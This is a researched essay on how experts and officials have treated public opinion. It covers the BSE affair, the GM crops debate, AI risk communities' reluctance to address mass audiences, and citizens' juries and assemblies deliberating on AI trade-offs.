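British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other animals. In 1989 a scientific working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgement was wrong. Ministers and officials spent the next seven years telling people that British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press.

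In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, causing a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days. The new form of the disease has killed about 180 people in Britain.

A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers believed the risk was remote. But they had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry concluded that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake. Officials had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were settled, and people felt betrayed when the news came out.

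The officials expected people to panic if they heard about the uncertainty, so they seem to have held the competence claim. They may also have had tactical reasons for not disclosing the uncertainty, since newspapers could exaggerate any doubt and foreign buyers might react badly even if the public behaved sensibly.

But tactical reasons do not explain everything the inquiry found. Nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who had to enforce the precautions, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord, one of the riskiest tissues, still attached to carcasses in slaughterhouses. Briefing meat inspectors was very unlikely to cause a panic. The most likely explanation is that officials came to believe their own reassurances. That would have directly affected health, because people take less care over a precaution when they think there is no danger.

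Of these cases, BSE has the best evidence that a low opinion of the public did harm, because the inquiry could read internal documents and question those responsible. Even so, some loss of trust was inevitable. People died of a disease that ministers had said they would not catch, and the public would probably have been angry even with a government that had been completely open and made the same honest mistake. The inquiry thought that people respond rationally when officials admit doubt, and are more willing to accept reassurance later. That is a reasonable judgement, but Britain had not tried admitting doubt.

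### The House of Lords diagnoses a crisis of trust

The same year, a House of Lords committee published *Science and Society*, which criticised the deficit model. Lord Jenkin, who chaired the inquiry, summed up its conclusions in Parliament (Hansard, 2001). The committee found that the public had a large appetite for popular science but was sceptical of what scientists told it, and called this "a crisis of trust". It wanted two-way dialogue to replace top-down efforts to improve public understanding of science, and it wanted regulators to meet in public.

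On values, Jenkin quoted the committee's report as saying that people who reject what experts tell them may have nothing against science, but may object to experts treating the whole issue as a scientific one and leaving out other legitimate concerns. This is very close to Wynne's view. Wynne was one of the committee's two specialist advisers, and the other was John Durant, who had helped to write the science quiz. The report shows that these ideas had reached Parliament, but because Wynne advised the committee, it isn't independent evidence that they were correct.

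The committee also gave some support to a rival explanation, that people had become less deferential to everyone in authority. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's summary (2000), politicians and journalists, like scientists, lacked public trust. If the rival explanation was right, better dialogue about science could have fixed only part of the problem.

According to Jenkin, the government accepted almost all of the 26 recommendations, though it refused to set aside money to reward scientists for communicating with the public. But the old view persisted. In the same debate Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, praised the report and then made the persuasion claim, saying that people often object to science more at first than "once the issues are clearly explained". His example was stem cell research, on which members of both Houses had received many objections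 before the vote but no letters about the decision afterwards. But nobody had polled the objectors, who may have given up because they had lost.

### A national debate about GM crops

The government tried the new approach on GM crops. By then British retailers had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, Monsanto had shipped unlabelled GM soya to Europe, and protesters had attacked the fields where the government was testing GM crops. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body whose members disagreed about GM crops, recommended a public debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow them commercially. Ministers promised to take lay people's views into account alongside those of expert advisers (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*).

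*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the "GM Nation?" debate worked. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops to find out which questions mattered to people, so that experts would not set the agenda alone. Eight workshops were made up of ordinary members of the public, and the ninth of people already active on the issue. The main debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003, while separate reviews looked at the science and the economics.

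| Part of the main debate | Who could take part | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Six national meetings | Anyone | About 1,000 people |
| All open meetings, including over 600 local ones | Anyone | About 20,000 people |
| Website | Anyone | Over 24,000 unique visitors |
| Feedback questionnaire | Anyone | 36,553 responses |
| Ten closed groups | A recruited cross-section of the public | 77 people |

The closed groups were a check on the open meetings, which were likely to attract people with strong views. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, the members read about GM crops and kept diaries of what they found.

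The result looked like a clear rejection of GM crops. The board that ran the debate reported that people were uneasy about them, did not trust the government or the companies, and mostly did not want the crops grown soon. About 86% of those who returned the questionnaire said they would not be happy to eat GM food.

The independent evaluators thought this overstated the opposition, although they called the debate an important experiment, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). A survey that began the day after the debate closed explains their doubts. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that interviewers spoke to 1,363 people chosen to match the population, of whom only 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% did neither. The debate's questionnaire had about 27 times as many respondents, but that doesn't make its results representative if most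 respondents chose to take part. The two exercises asked different questions, so the gap of 50 percentage points is only a rough guide.

The survey also found that many people were ambivalent. While 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, 56% expected GM crops to benefit developing countries. The debate drew mainly people who already held firm views, so it was bound to miss much of this ambivalence.

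The closed groups were better evidence about the persuasion claim, because their members had not volunteered out of strong feeling and answered the questionnaire before and after studying the issue. The board concluded that people became more opposed as they learned more. The later American finding that the strongest opponents of GM food know least might lead one to expect the opposite. But the groups had only 77 members and no control group, and two weeks of looking up GM food in the newspapers of 2003 was not a balanced briefing.

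The board had no money for an evaluation, so the evaluators offered their services and began late. They also had to press the board to say what would count as success, and one of its eventual answers was that its report should have some impact on the government. In *Conduct of the GM public debate*, the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee called the exercise innovative and examined whether ministers had given it enough money and publicity.

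Public concern had little visible effect on the main decision. In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape. The farm trials alone would have suggested the same decision, since they had found less wildlife in fields of GM beet and rape than in conventional fields, and more in fields of GM maize. Public concern may have influenced the conditions of approval, which included making the GM industry pay for any compensation to other farmers. Three weeks later Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it, saying the conditions had made it uneconomic. British farmers never grew it commercially.

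*Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the debate's official aim as giving ministers information about public views "to inform decision making". Ministers arguably kept this modest promise, but many of the 20,000 people who attended probably hoped to do more than provide information.

It is unclear how far dismissing the public caused GM crops to fail in Britain. Critics of the deficit model can point to the difference between GM tomato paste and GM soya. The paste was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until the wider controversy affected it. The soya was unlabelled, so shoppers could not choose to avoid it. But there are other possible causes. The soya arrived around the time that BSE destroyed confidence in official advice about food. Scientists then argued in public over whether GM potatoes had harmed rats, campaign groups were well organised,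 and crops designed to survive weedkiller offered shoppers very little benefit.

The United States is a difficult case for the critics. Companies introduced GM crops there in the 1990s without a national debate or compulsory labels, and Americans ate them for decades without protest on the British scale, even though many told pollsters they had doubts. Leaving the public out was therefore not enough to make the technology fail. Doing so may have been riskier in Britain, where BSE had just taught people that official reassurances could be wrong, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle this. Experiments on perceived legitimacy can at least vary the consultation and keep everything else the same.

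## 2001 to 2022: why AI risk communities avoided mass audiences

The BSE inquiry could read officials' internal papers to find out what they thought of the public. The nearest equivalent for the AI risk communities is what their members wrote for each other, much of it on open forums. Members gave many reasons for avoiding mass audiences, most of them tactical. Some reasons relied on the persuasion claim, and a few people seem to have believed that the public could not follow the argument at all.

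AI risk communities did not avoid mass audiences entirely, but they mostly did not try to win over voters. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) trace the field's main ideas to papers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the early 2000s, and note that several popular books followed. A TED talk by Bostrom has more than 2.5 million views.

### Yudkowsky on biased judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, was among the first to warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he reviewed several decades of psychology experiments for an academic book about global catastrophes.

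Some of these experiments were about scope neglect, the tendency to ignore how big a problem is. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. One group offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, another offered $78 to save 20,000, and the third offered $88 to save 200,000. Another study found that when the risk of death from drinking water rose 600-fold, people would pay only four times as much to remove it.

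Scope neglect would distort the trade-off between safety and delay. Under the condition Δp × L > D, a catastrophe a hundred times as bad justifies a hundred times as much delay. If people treated the catastrophe as they treated the birds, they would accept only about 10% more delay. However, each group in the bird study saw only one number, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. A citizens' jury that compared several figures might do better.

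People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call availability. In one study, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Their mistakes closely matched what newspapers chose to report. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate the risk of one.

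This is evidence for the competence claim, but Yudkowsky thought experts were biased too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Doctors gave the patients they were most confident had pneumonia an average chance of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and called this "complete gibberish".

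The deficit model is right only if the public reasons worse than experts do. Most of Yudkowsky's evidence suggests that everyone reasons badly, and some of it suggests that knowledge can make people reason worse. In experiments on gun control and affirmative action, politically knowledgeable students were more biased because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked. Kahan and colleagues later found something similar for climate change. Yudkowsky called awareness of bias "dangerous knowledge" for anyone who looks for bias only in opponents.

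One experiment in the chapter gives reason to doubt juries of any kind. Researchers asked people whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. When people knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24% thought it had been negligent, but 57% did when they also heard that a flood had happened. Telling people to avoid hindsight made almost no difference (56%). But this doesn't show that experts would have done better.

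Yudkowsky wanted specialists to handle technical questions. He thought a committee studying a possible physics disaster should include physicists, ideally ones who also understand cognitive biases. Ordinary citizens have no obvious place on such a committee, but its question is factual. The chapter is mainly a warning to people who estimate risks, and anyone who used it to justify ignoring the public would be making the mistake he warned about.

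### The fidelity model

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. It has been a major source of ideas, funding and recruits for AI safety. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps organise the movement, set out its "fidelity model" of how ideas spread.

In this model, spreading ideas is like the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line until it comes out garbled. A method of communication has high fidelity if it can carry many ideas, explain them in depth, let the audience respond, and reach people in a setting where they might change their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, while an angry political argument on Twitter fails all of them.

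The centre had in mind the bad experience with press coverage of "earning to give". Some effective altruists had proposed taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary, and the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote a 15-page academic paper on when this makes sense. Newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

The centre also worried that publicity would permanently put off potential supporters. Suppose 1,000 people would support an idea if someone explained it properly. A crude article reaches them all, wins over 50 and puts 300 off for good. The movement has grown by 50, but it can now never have more than 700 of those 1,000.

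The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* advises spreading ideas in person, locally and through detailed research, and relying less on mass media.

Most of this is the tactical claim, because a short newspaper article would distort a complicated idea even if all its readers were professors. But the centre also assumed that many people would like its ideas if they understood them, which is the persuasion claim. The centre applied the model to effective altruism as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence of what people thought about publicity for AI risk.

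The centre also had reasons unrelated to distortion for avoiding mass audiences. It found that getting people to like its ideas was harder than making people aware of them, so it concentrated on those who were already sympathetic. It also believed that some individuals, because of their resources and circumstances, could do far more good than others. An organisation with those priorities has little reason to address the general public, even if it thinks the public is intelligent.

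The fidelity model is a good argument for citizens' juries. A jury that spends four days questioning witnesses can cover many ideas in depth, and its members can answer back. The centre should have found juries attractive if distortion had been its only worry, but it also wanted to pass its ideas on intact, and a jury might reject them or suggest different ones.

### Objections to avoiding journalists

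Some effective altruists thought the movement's media policy was a mistake. Arepo (2022), in *Revisiting EA's media policy*, complained that the movement had adopted it without research or much discussion of the downsides. The post appeared in December 2022, when press coverage was very hostile. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's best-known donors, had recently collapsed. Arepo argued that if supporters keep quiet, journalists will hear mostly from critics.

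A journalist from The Economist wanted to write about a hotel in Blackpool where effective altruists could live while they worked on their projects. A friend advised against it, so Arepo and the other organisers asked the journalist not to come, then turned the journalist away at the door. The Economist ran the article anyway. It reported that none of the residents was keen to talk and ended with a local hotelier complaining about the noise.

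Arepo also doubted that distortion was always bad. Peter Singer's philosophical argument for animal welfare led to an animal rights movement with rather different ideas, and later led some people to simply eat less meat. Arepo thought both had been good for animals.

Arepo's most direct challenge to the persuasion claim was that people who reject an idea may have noticed something wrong with it rather than misunderstood it. Arepo thought public critics of effective altruism seemed to have their facts right but disliked the ideas or the way the movement applied them. Arepo also argued that by keeping its reasoning from the public, the movement was giving up billions of chances for somebody to improve that reasoning, which is an argument against the relevance claim as well.

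Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, defended the policy in a reply. Habryka wanted it to be less centralised but thought avoiding journalists was a healthy habit, like not smoking. Habryka said that almost everyone they knew who had given an interview about the community regretted it, because journalists twisted their words. Other people had been treated fairly, and one of them recalled a survey, but could not find it, in which about a fifth of people who had been in the news thought the coverage was badly wrong.

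Habryka's argument is tactical because it concerns journalists, not their readers. The centre was also changing its approach to the media by then. Its new head of communications had agreed with many of Arepo's criticisms and planned to deal with the media much more.

### Information hazards

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for true information that could cause harm if it spreads, such as a recipe for a deadly virus. Worrying about this doesn't require a low opinion of the public, because the recipe would be dangerous even if only one reader in a million had a laboratory and wanted to kill people.

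There are respectable precedents for withholding dangerous information. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged for journals to delay nuclear research papers in the 1940s so that the work would not help Germany.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for the general case for worrying about AI, which doesn't tell anyone how to build anything. That case could still do harm if it convinced a government or a company that AI was worth racing to build. *Democratising Risk – or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021) asked effective altruists to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". In the comments, one person defended limits on spreading dangerous information, such as ways to make untraceable poisons. Another replied that these were instructions, and that a movement should not treat arguments the same way. That seems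 right, because the public can debate whether anyone should build a weapon while the instructions for building it stay secret.

### Grace on slowing down AI

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, asked in December 2022 why people who thought AI might kill everyone had so rarely considered trying to slow it down. She found it striking that some of these people had spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it unrealistic to persuade other humans not to build a bad one.

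Grace suggested public campaigning as one way to slow AI, and many of the objections apply both to slowing AI and to publicising its dangers. The two are still distinct, because people could try to slow AI by lobbying the heads of a few companies, which would hardly involve the public.

| Objection Grace had heard | Type of claim | Grace's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A rival country or a reckless company would get there first | Tactical | It may be better for both sides to wait |
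| AI researchers would become enemies | Tactical | Many share the worry, and outsiders could campaign instead |
| Regulators don't understand advanced AI | Knowledge | Ignorant regulators slow things down all the time |
| A worried public would demand useless measures | Competence | Vague dislike can still slow a technology |
| Only an intellectual elite can follow the argument | Competence | Strangers often find it easy to accept |

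The worry about making enemies was partly social, because safety researchers were often friends with the people building more powerful AI. In a 2022 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, the blogger Scott Alexander asked the audience to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". Grace also cites Yudkowsky on the worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading labs. An insider strategy depends on staying on good terms with insiders, so a public campaign is riskier for anyone who has already chosen that strategy.

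Grace tested the race argument with a simple game. Two sides have ten units of wealth each and must decide whether to build AI, which costs one unit. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other has. In an ordinary arms race, each side should build whatever the other does. But suppose that there is a 50% chance of losing everything if either side builds. One side's average gain or loss is then:

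| | Other side builds | Other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side waits | −10 | 0 |

A side that builds alone pays one unit for an equal chance of winning ten or losing ten, so it loses one unit on average. The best choice is now to copy the other side. If the chance of disaster is p, building alone is worth

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p,

which is less than nothing when p is above 45%. If the other side is building, a side that joins in gets −1 − 10p, and one that waits gets −10, so it is better to wait only when p is above 90%. Grace invented the payoffs, so these thresholds are not estimates of anything real. In a more detailed model, Grace put the chance of doom at only 7% and assumed that half the benefit of one side's safety work reached its rival. It was still best for that side to put everything into safety, even though the rival was racing.

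The game also shows when publicity would cause a race. A rival that hears only that the winner takes everything has a reason to build, whereas both sides have a reason to wait if publicity convinces them that p is high. People who accept the fidelity model might expect the winner-takes-everything message to spread more easily, but nobody had tested that prediction.

The belief that only an elite can follow the argument is the clearest example of the competence claim in these texts. Grace described it as a common objection but disagreed with it, and guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI risk communities. Grace had discussed AI risk with many Uber drivers, a therapist, and a make-up artist who had strong views on the dangers of advanced AI, and couldn't remember ever having trouble. But drivers tend to be polite to their passengers, and someone can agree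 that superintelligent robots sound bad without being able to weigh the risk against the benefits.

Grace's reply about ignorant regulators is that obstructing a technology takes much less understanding than running it well, so people who simply dislike it can slow it down. This is an argument for involving the public even if the deficit model is true. But it appeals only to people who want a broad slowdown, since such obstruction would also delay useful and harmless AI.

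### Cremer and Kemp's case for wider deliberation

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research centres on catastrophic risk in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field. They argued that its most influential approach combined three unusual beliefs. Transhumanists see great value in humans becoming enhanced or even digital beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermists think that in some decisions the effects on the distant future should matter most.

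Cremer and Kemp had limited evidence of how rare these beliefs are. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp called for more research on what ordinary people think about extinction, which psychologists had only begun to study. They also accepted that an unusual belief can be correct.

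Unusual values matter because they affect what researchers count as a risk. Under Bostrom's early definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without much new technology would count as a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would disagree. A researcher who defines catastrophe this way will also see a long delay to AI as dangerous in itself.

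Cremer and Kemp therefore wanted researchers to study separately how likely extinction is and which futures are desirable. They proposed surveys, a more varied field, and assemblies where citizens from around the world would discuss the future they want. Policy recommendations would go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens.

Cremer and Kemp denied the competence claim, writing that the problem is not a public "riddled with cognitive biases" that make it unconcerned about catastrophes. They noted that the public has little support for using nuclear weapons, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping policies. But people can care about catastrophes and still neglect their scale, so this evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky. Cremer and Kemp also cited theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better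 than groups of more able but similar people. But diversity helps a group only if its members have something useful to contribute, which the public plausibly does on trade-offs, but less plausibly on the technical side of AI.

Cremer and Kemp were more persuasive about the danger of extreme remedies. Bostrom had written that a world in which individuals could easily make weapons of mass destruction might need constant surveillance of everyone. His case was hypothetical, but how much tyranny to risk for safety is a question about trade-offs. Cremer and Kemp expected ordinary citizens to restrain proposals like this.

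### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

Cremer reported that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Several funders then replied publicly that they welcomed criticism, and MacAskill offered to help pay for more of it. These replies were reassuring, but they don't show that the scholars' fears were baseless.

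Other commenters attacked the argument. One thought the paper tried to cover too much and often asserted things without arguing for them, and complained that it ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. Future generations cannot vote, and if extinction matters mainly because it would prevent their lives, today's citizens are judging a loss that falls mostly on others. Leaving the judgment to experts doesn't solve this problem, since future generations didn't elect them either.

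Another reply is that research depends on specialisation. Nobody expects seismologists to be a cross-section of the population, and a small field may get more done if its members share assumptions and don't have to keep defending them. A field that follows majority opinion may also neglect unpopular causes, while governments and large charities already pay for what most people care about. If researchers in 2005 had needed a citizens' assembly to approve work on AI risk, they might never have started.

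These are good reasons to let unrepresentative people choose what to study, but they don't give those people a right to decide policy for everyone else. A philanthropist can pay for research on almost anything without asking the public, but everyone has to live with a law that delays new medicines or puts the population under surveillance. Unpopular causes have usually advanced by convincing people, which a movement can't do if it avoids talking to them.

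### How common was contempt for the public?

Forum posts are not a representative sample of members' views, because people write them when they have something to argue about and readers choose which ones to vote for. Arepo's criticism of the media policy scored 239 points and Habryka's defence of it scored 132, so both views had support, but the scores don't measure what most members thought. Grace admitted to having only a "one-person window" into a large community.

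Research on AI risk communities has mostly looked at questions other than why they avoided mass audiences. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examined the AI safety community's forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions to find out how it sustains itself, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the study's findings on close-knit networks and reliance on reputation, and the risk that members will all think alike. People in such a community could easily overlook the public without despising it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on questions such as what the first human-level AI would look like. The UCL survey of AI researchers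 mostly reached people outside the AI risk communities.

The evidence in the texts differs for each claim. The persuasion claim was an explicit part of the fidelity model, which guided an influential organisation. The knowledge claim appears in complaints about regulators, though the people Grace was answering admitted that everyone was ignorant about machines that did not yet exist. The evidence for the competence claim is mostly second-hand. Grace met it often enough to call it common, but was arguing against it and may have described it unkindly. Hardly anyone stated the relevance claim. It is more visible in what people left out, since they wrote a lot about how to convey ideas to the public and very little about what they might learn from the public.

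Tactical reasons are the most common in these texts, and they are probably sincere, because members gave them to each other with no need to be diplomatic. They also depended on circumstances, which ChatGPT changed. It was released three weeks before Grace's essay appeared, and it introduced millions of people to AI without any help from the AI risk communities. Keeping quiet could no longer keep the subject out of the news, and in 2023 some of the same people began to campaign in public.

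## 2019 to 2026: citizens' juries and assemblies weigh AI trade-offs

Citizens' juries on AI had already begun to meet when Cremer and Kemp called for citizens' assemblies on catastrophic risk. Those early juries discussed the use of AI in hospitals, policing and job applications, and later ones have also mostly kept to everyday uses. Even so, they are a useful test of the competence and relevance claims.

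### Accuracy or an explanation?

Some of the most accurate AI systems are "black boxes", meaning nobody can say exactly how they reached a decision. In February 2019 two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, commissioned the juries together with a patient safety research centre.

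The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied for 36 places (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The organisers chose people who roughly matched the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' views on automated decisions to those in a national survey, so that neither enthusiasts nor opponents would dominate. Each juror received £500.

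The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. For each use, they voted for one of three imaginary systems.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Jobs | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below a human expert | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | Same as a human expert | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
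| C | Above a human expert | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A simple calculation shows how the same person could reasonably vote differently on strokes and jobs. Suppose that System C makes 20 fewer mistakes than System A in every 100 decisions. Write Δa for that gain in accuracy (0.2), L for the harm that one mistake does, and E for the value of an explanation. C is the better choice when

Δa × L > E.

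A missed stroke can kill, so let L be 100. An explanation is worth little to someone who needs treatment at once, so let E be 5. Then Δa × L is 20, and C is much the better choice. One juror pointed out that, according to the evidence they had heard, most stroke patients never ask how doctors made the diagnosis. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was always one best person for the job, so a mistake matters less, and we can let L be 10. Then Δa × L is 2. E is still at least 5, because rejected applicants can use an explanation to do better next time, so A is the better choice.

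For crime, only eight jurors chose the most accurate system, even though L is high because a wrong prediction can ruin an offender's life or endanger the public. Some jurors doubted that AI could predict reoffending, and one thought accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway". Others thought an explanation would help offenders to change. The calculation can reflect these reasons. If the real gain in accuracy is only 0.05 and an explanation is worth 10, then Δa × L is 5 and System A is better even though L is 100.

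This is good evidence against the competence claim. The jurors gave reasons on both sides and changed their choice when the facts changed. The two juries also voted similarly on everything except recruitment, where the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems and 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B.

But both juries had the same facilitators, witnesses and materials, so any slant would have affected both. Van der Veer and colleagues admit that the choice of witnesses may have influenced the votes. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from job applicants or offenders.

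Survey experiments offer a partial check because their participants hear no witnesses. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read short definitions, then used a slider to trade accuracy against explanation for five uses of AI. They generally put accuracy first, which agrees with the juries on health care but less well with their votes on crime.

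The jurors' views on health care also differed from those of many doctors. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, though nobody had asked them to give up accuracy for it. The researchers concluded that a law entitling everyone to an explanation in all circumstances might not serve patients well, and that the rules should differ between fields. They say the findings informed guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on explaining AI decisions.

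The trade-off was partly artificial, because the organisers picked the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. In practice, a simple model that people can understand is sometimes as accurate as a complicated one.

### Five later groups

Later groups had broader questions. In March and April 2023 a national jury considered when, if ever, Australian health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors worked online for 15 days and then met for three days in Sydney (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024, *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*).

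During its presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, Belgium asked 60 citizens how AI should develop in Europe. The presidency published their conclusions in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

That autumn IPPOSI, an Irish organisation of patient groups, scientists and companies, ran a jury on AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury wanted strong legislation. TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* adds that the jurors endorsed early use of AI where the risk is low.

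In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people, from whom the organisers recruited the assembly's members.

The most recent group met in spring 2026 to advise Snohomish County, north of Seattle, on its own use of AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the number of residents as 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both give it as 29. Barrett and Greene report that the organisers put together a group of 40 and that most of them took part, which probably explains the difference.

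| Group | Members | Length | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | 30, of whom 28 finished | 18 days, mostly online | AI in diagnosis | 15 recommendations |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | AI in Europe | Nine key messages |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | 12 weeks, partly online | AI in health care | 25 recommendations |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Four days | AI in society | 20 proposals |
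| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 | Three weekends | AI in county services | 35 recommendations |

The length of the Irish jury comes from Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*.

### Did members understand the evidence?

The published accounts of these groups don't report any test of what members learned. The closest measure is from Australia, where the organisers asked jurors how knowledgeable they felt. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proportion who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%. But people can feel knowledgeable without being so, as the strongest opponents of GM food did.

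Frost and colleagues also searched the transcripts and found jurors citing evidence, giving reasons and weighing trade-offs, which are signs of competence. But the researchers picked out one or two good examples of each and could not tell whether all the jurors had engaged with the evidence equally.

The Belgian organisers deliberately left out any explanation of how AI works because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". This is almost the opposite of the deficit model. As a result, some passages in the panel's text are weak. For example, the panel described AI systems in warfare as "rational and insensitive to emotions" and suggested that they might therefore decide against entering a conflict. An engineer could have told the panel that a system without emotions can still make terrible mistakes.

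Other members understood difficult points about training data well. A juror in Coventry noticed that data on kidney transplants would be skewed towards people who were already fairly healthy, since very ill patients are less likely to receive a kidney. That data would give an AI system little information about how the sickest patients might benefit. In Australia, one juror objected to a rule that training data must represent the whole population, because a specialised dataset might work better for a minority group.

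### Attitudes after deliberation

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Scores are averages out of 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Can citizens drawn by lot develop a vision on complex issues? | 3.8 | 4.4 |
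| Do you trust the European institutions? | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Members became much more relaxed about AI, and more confident in people like themselves. Being consulted did not make them trust the EU more.

Swiss members also viewed AI more favourably by the end, according to an exit survey of 39 of them, and support for AI grew in the Australian jury. In Snohomish County, a participant who had hoped to "basically just stop everything" decided that AI could be useful for translation.

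This seems to support the persuasion claim, at least if the experts are the AI specialists who worry less than the public. But members also wanted more regulation, so they didn't simply adopt the AI industry's outlook. Learning about a technology also doesn't always make people like it more. Members of the closed groups in Britain's GM debate became more opposed, and Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were less keen to use it.

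The way the Belgian panel learned about AI may explain some of the change. Its first weekend began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and demonstrations usually show products working. The European Parliament also approved the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, between the first and second weekends, which might have reassured Belgians whether or not they were on the panel. Unlike some deliberative polls, the panel had no control group to check for this.

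### Real costs and vague recommendations

The British jurors had to give something up whichever system they chose. The later groups wrote their own recommendations and could ask for several good things at once. Some of what they wrote would be hard to disagree with or to act on:

- "Everyone must take responsibility for adapting" (Belgium)
- "Develop and adopt protective measures" for the world of work (Switzerland)
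- Training data "must strive to be adequately representative" (Australia)
- "Encourage and consider" making health AI free and open source (Australia)

Like lay people, professionals sometimes use vague wording. In the guidance that followed the British juries, they told organisations to be transparent and accountable.

Lack of time was part of the problem. The Australian organisers say in *Supplementary methods and results* (Carter, Aquino and Carolan, 2024) that the jury needed longer to work on its wording, and that a narrower question might have helped. Nearly a third of the jurors told Frost and colleagues that they had not had enough time.

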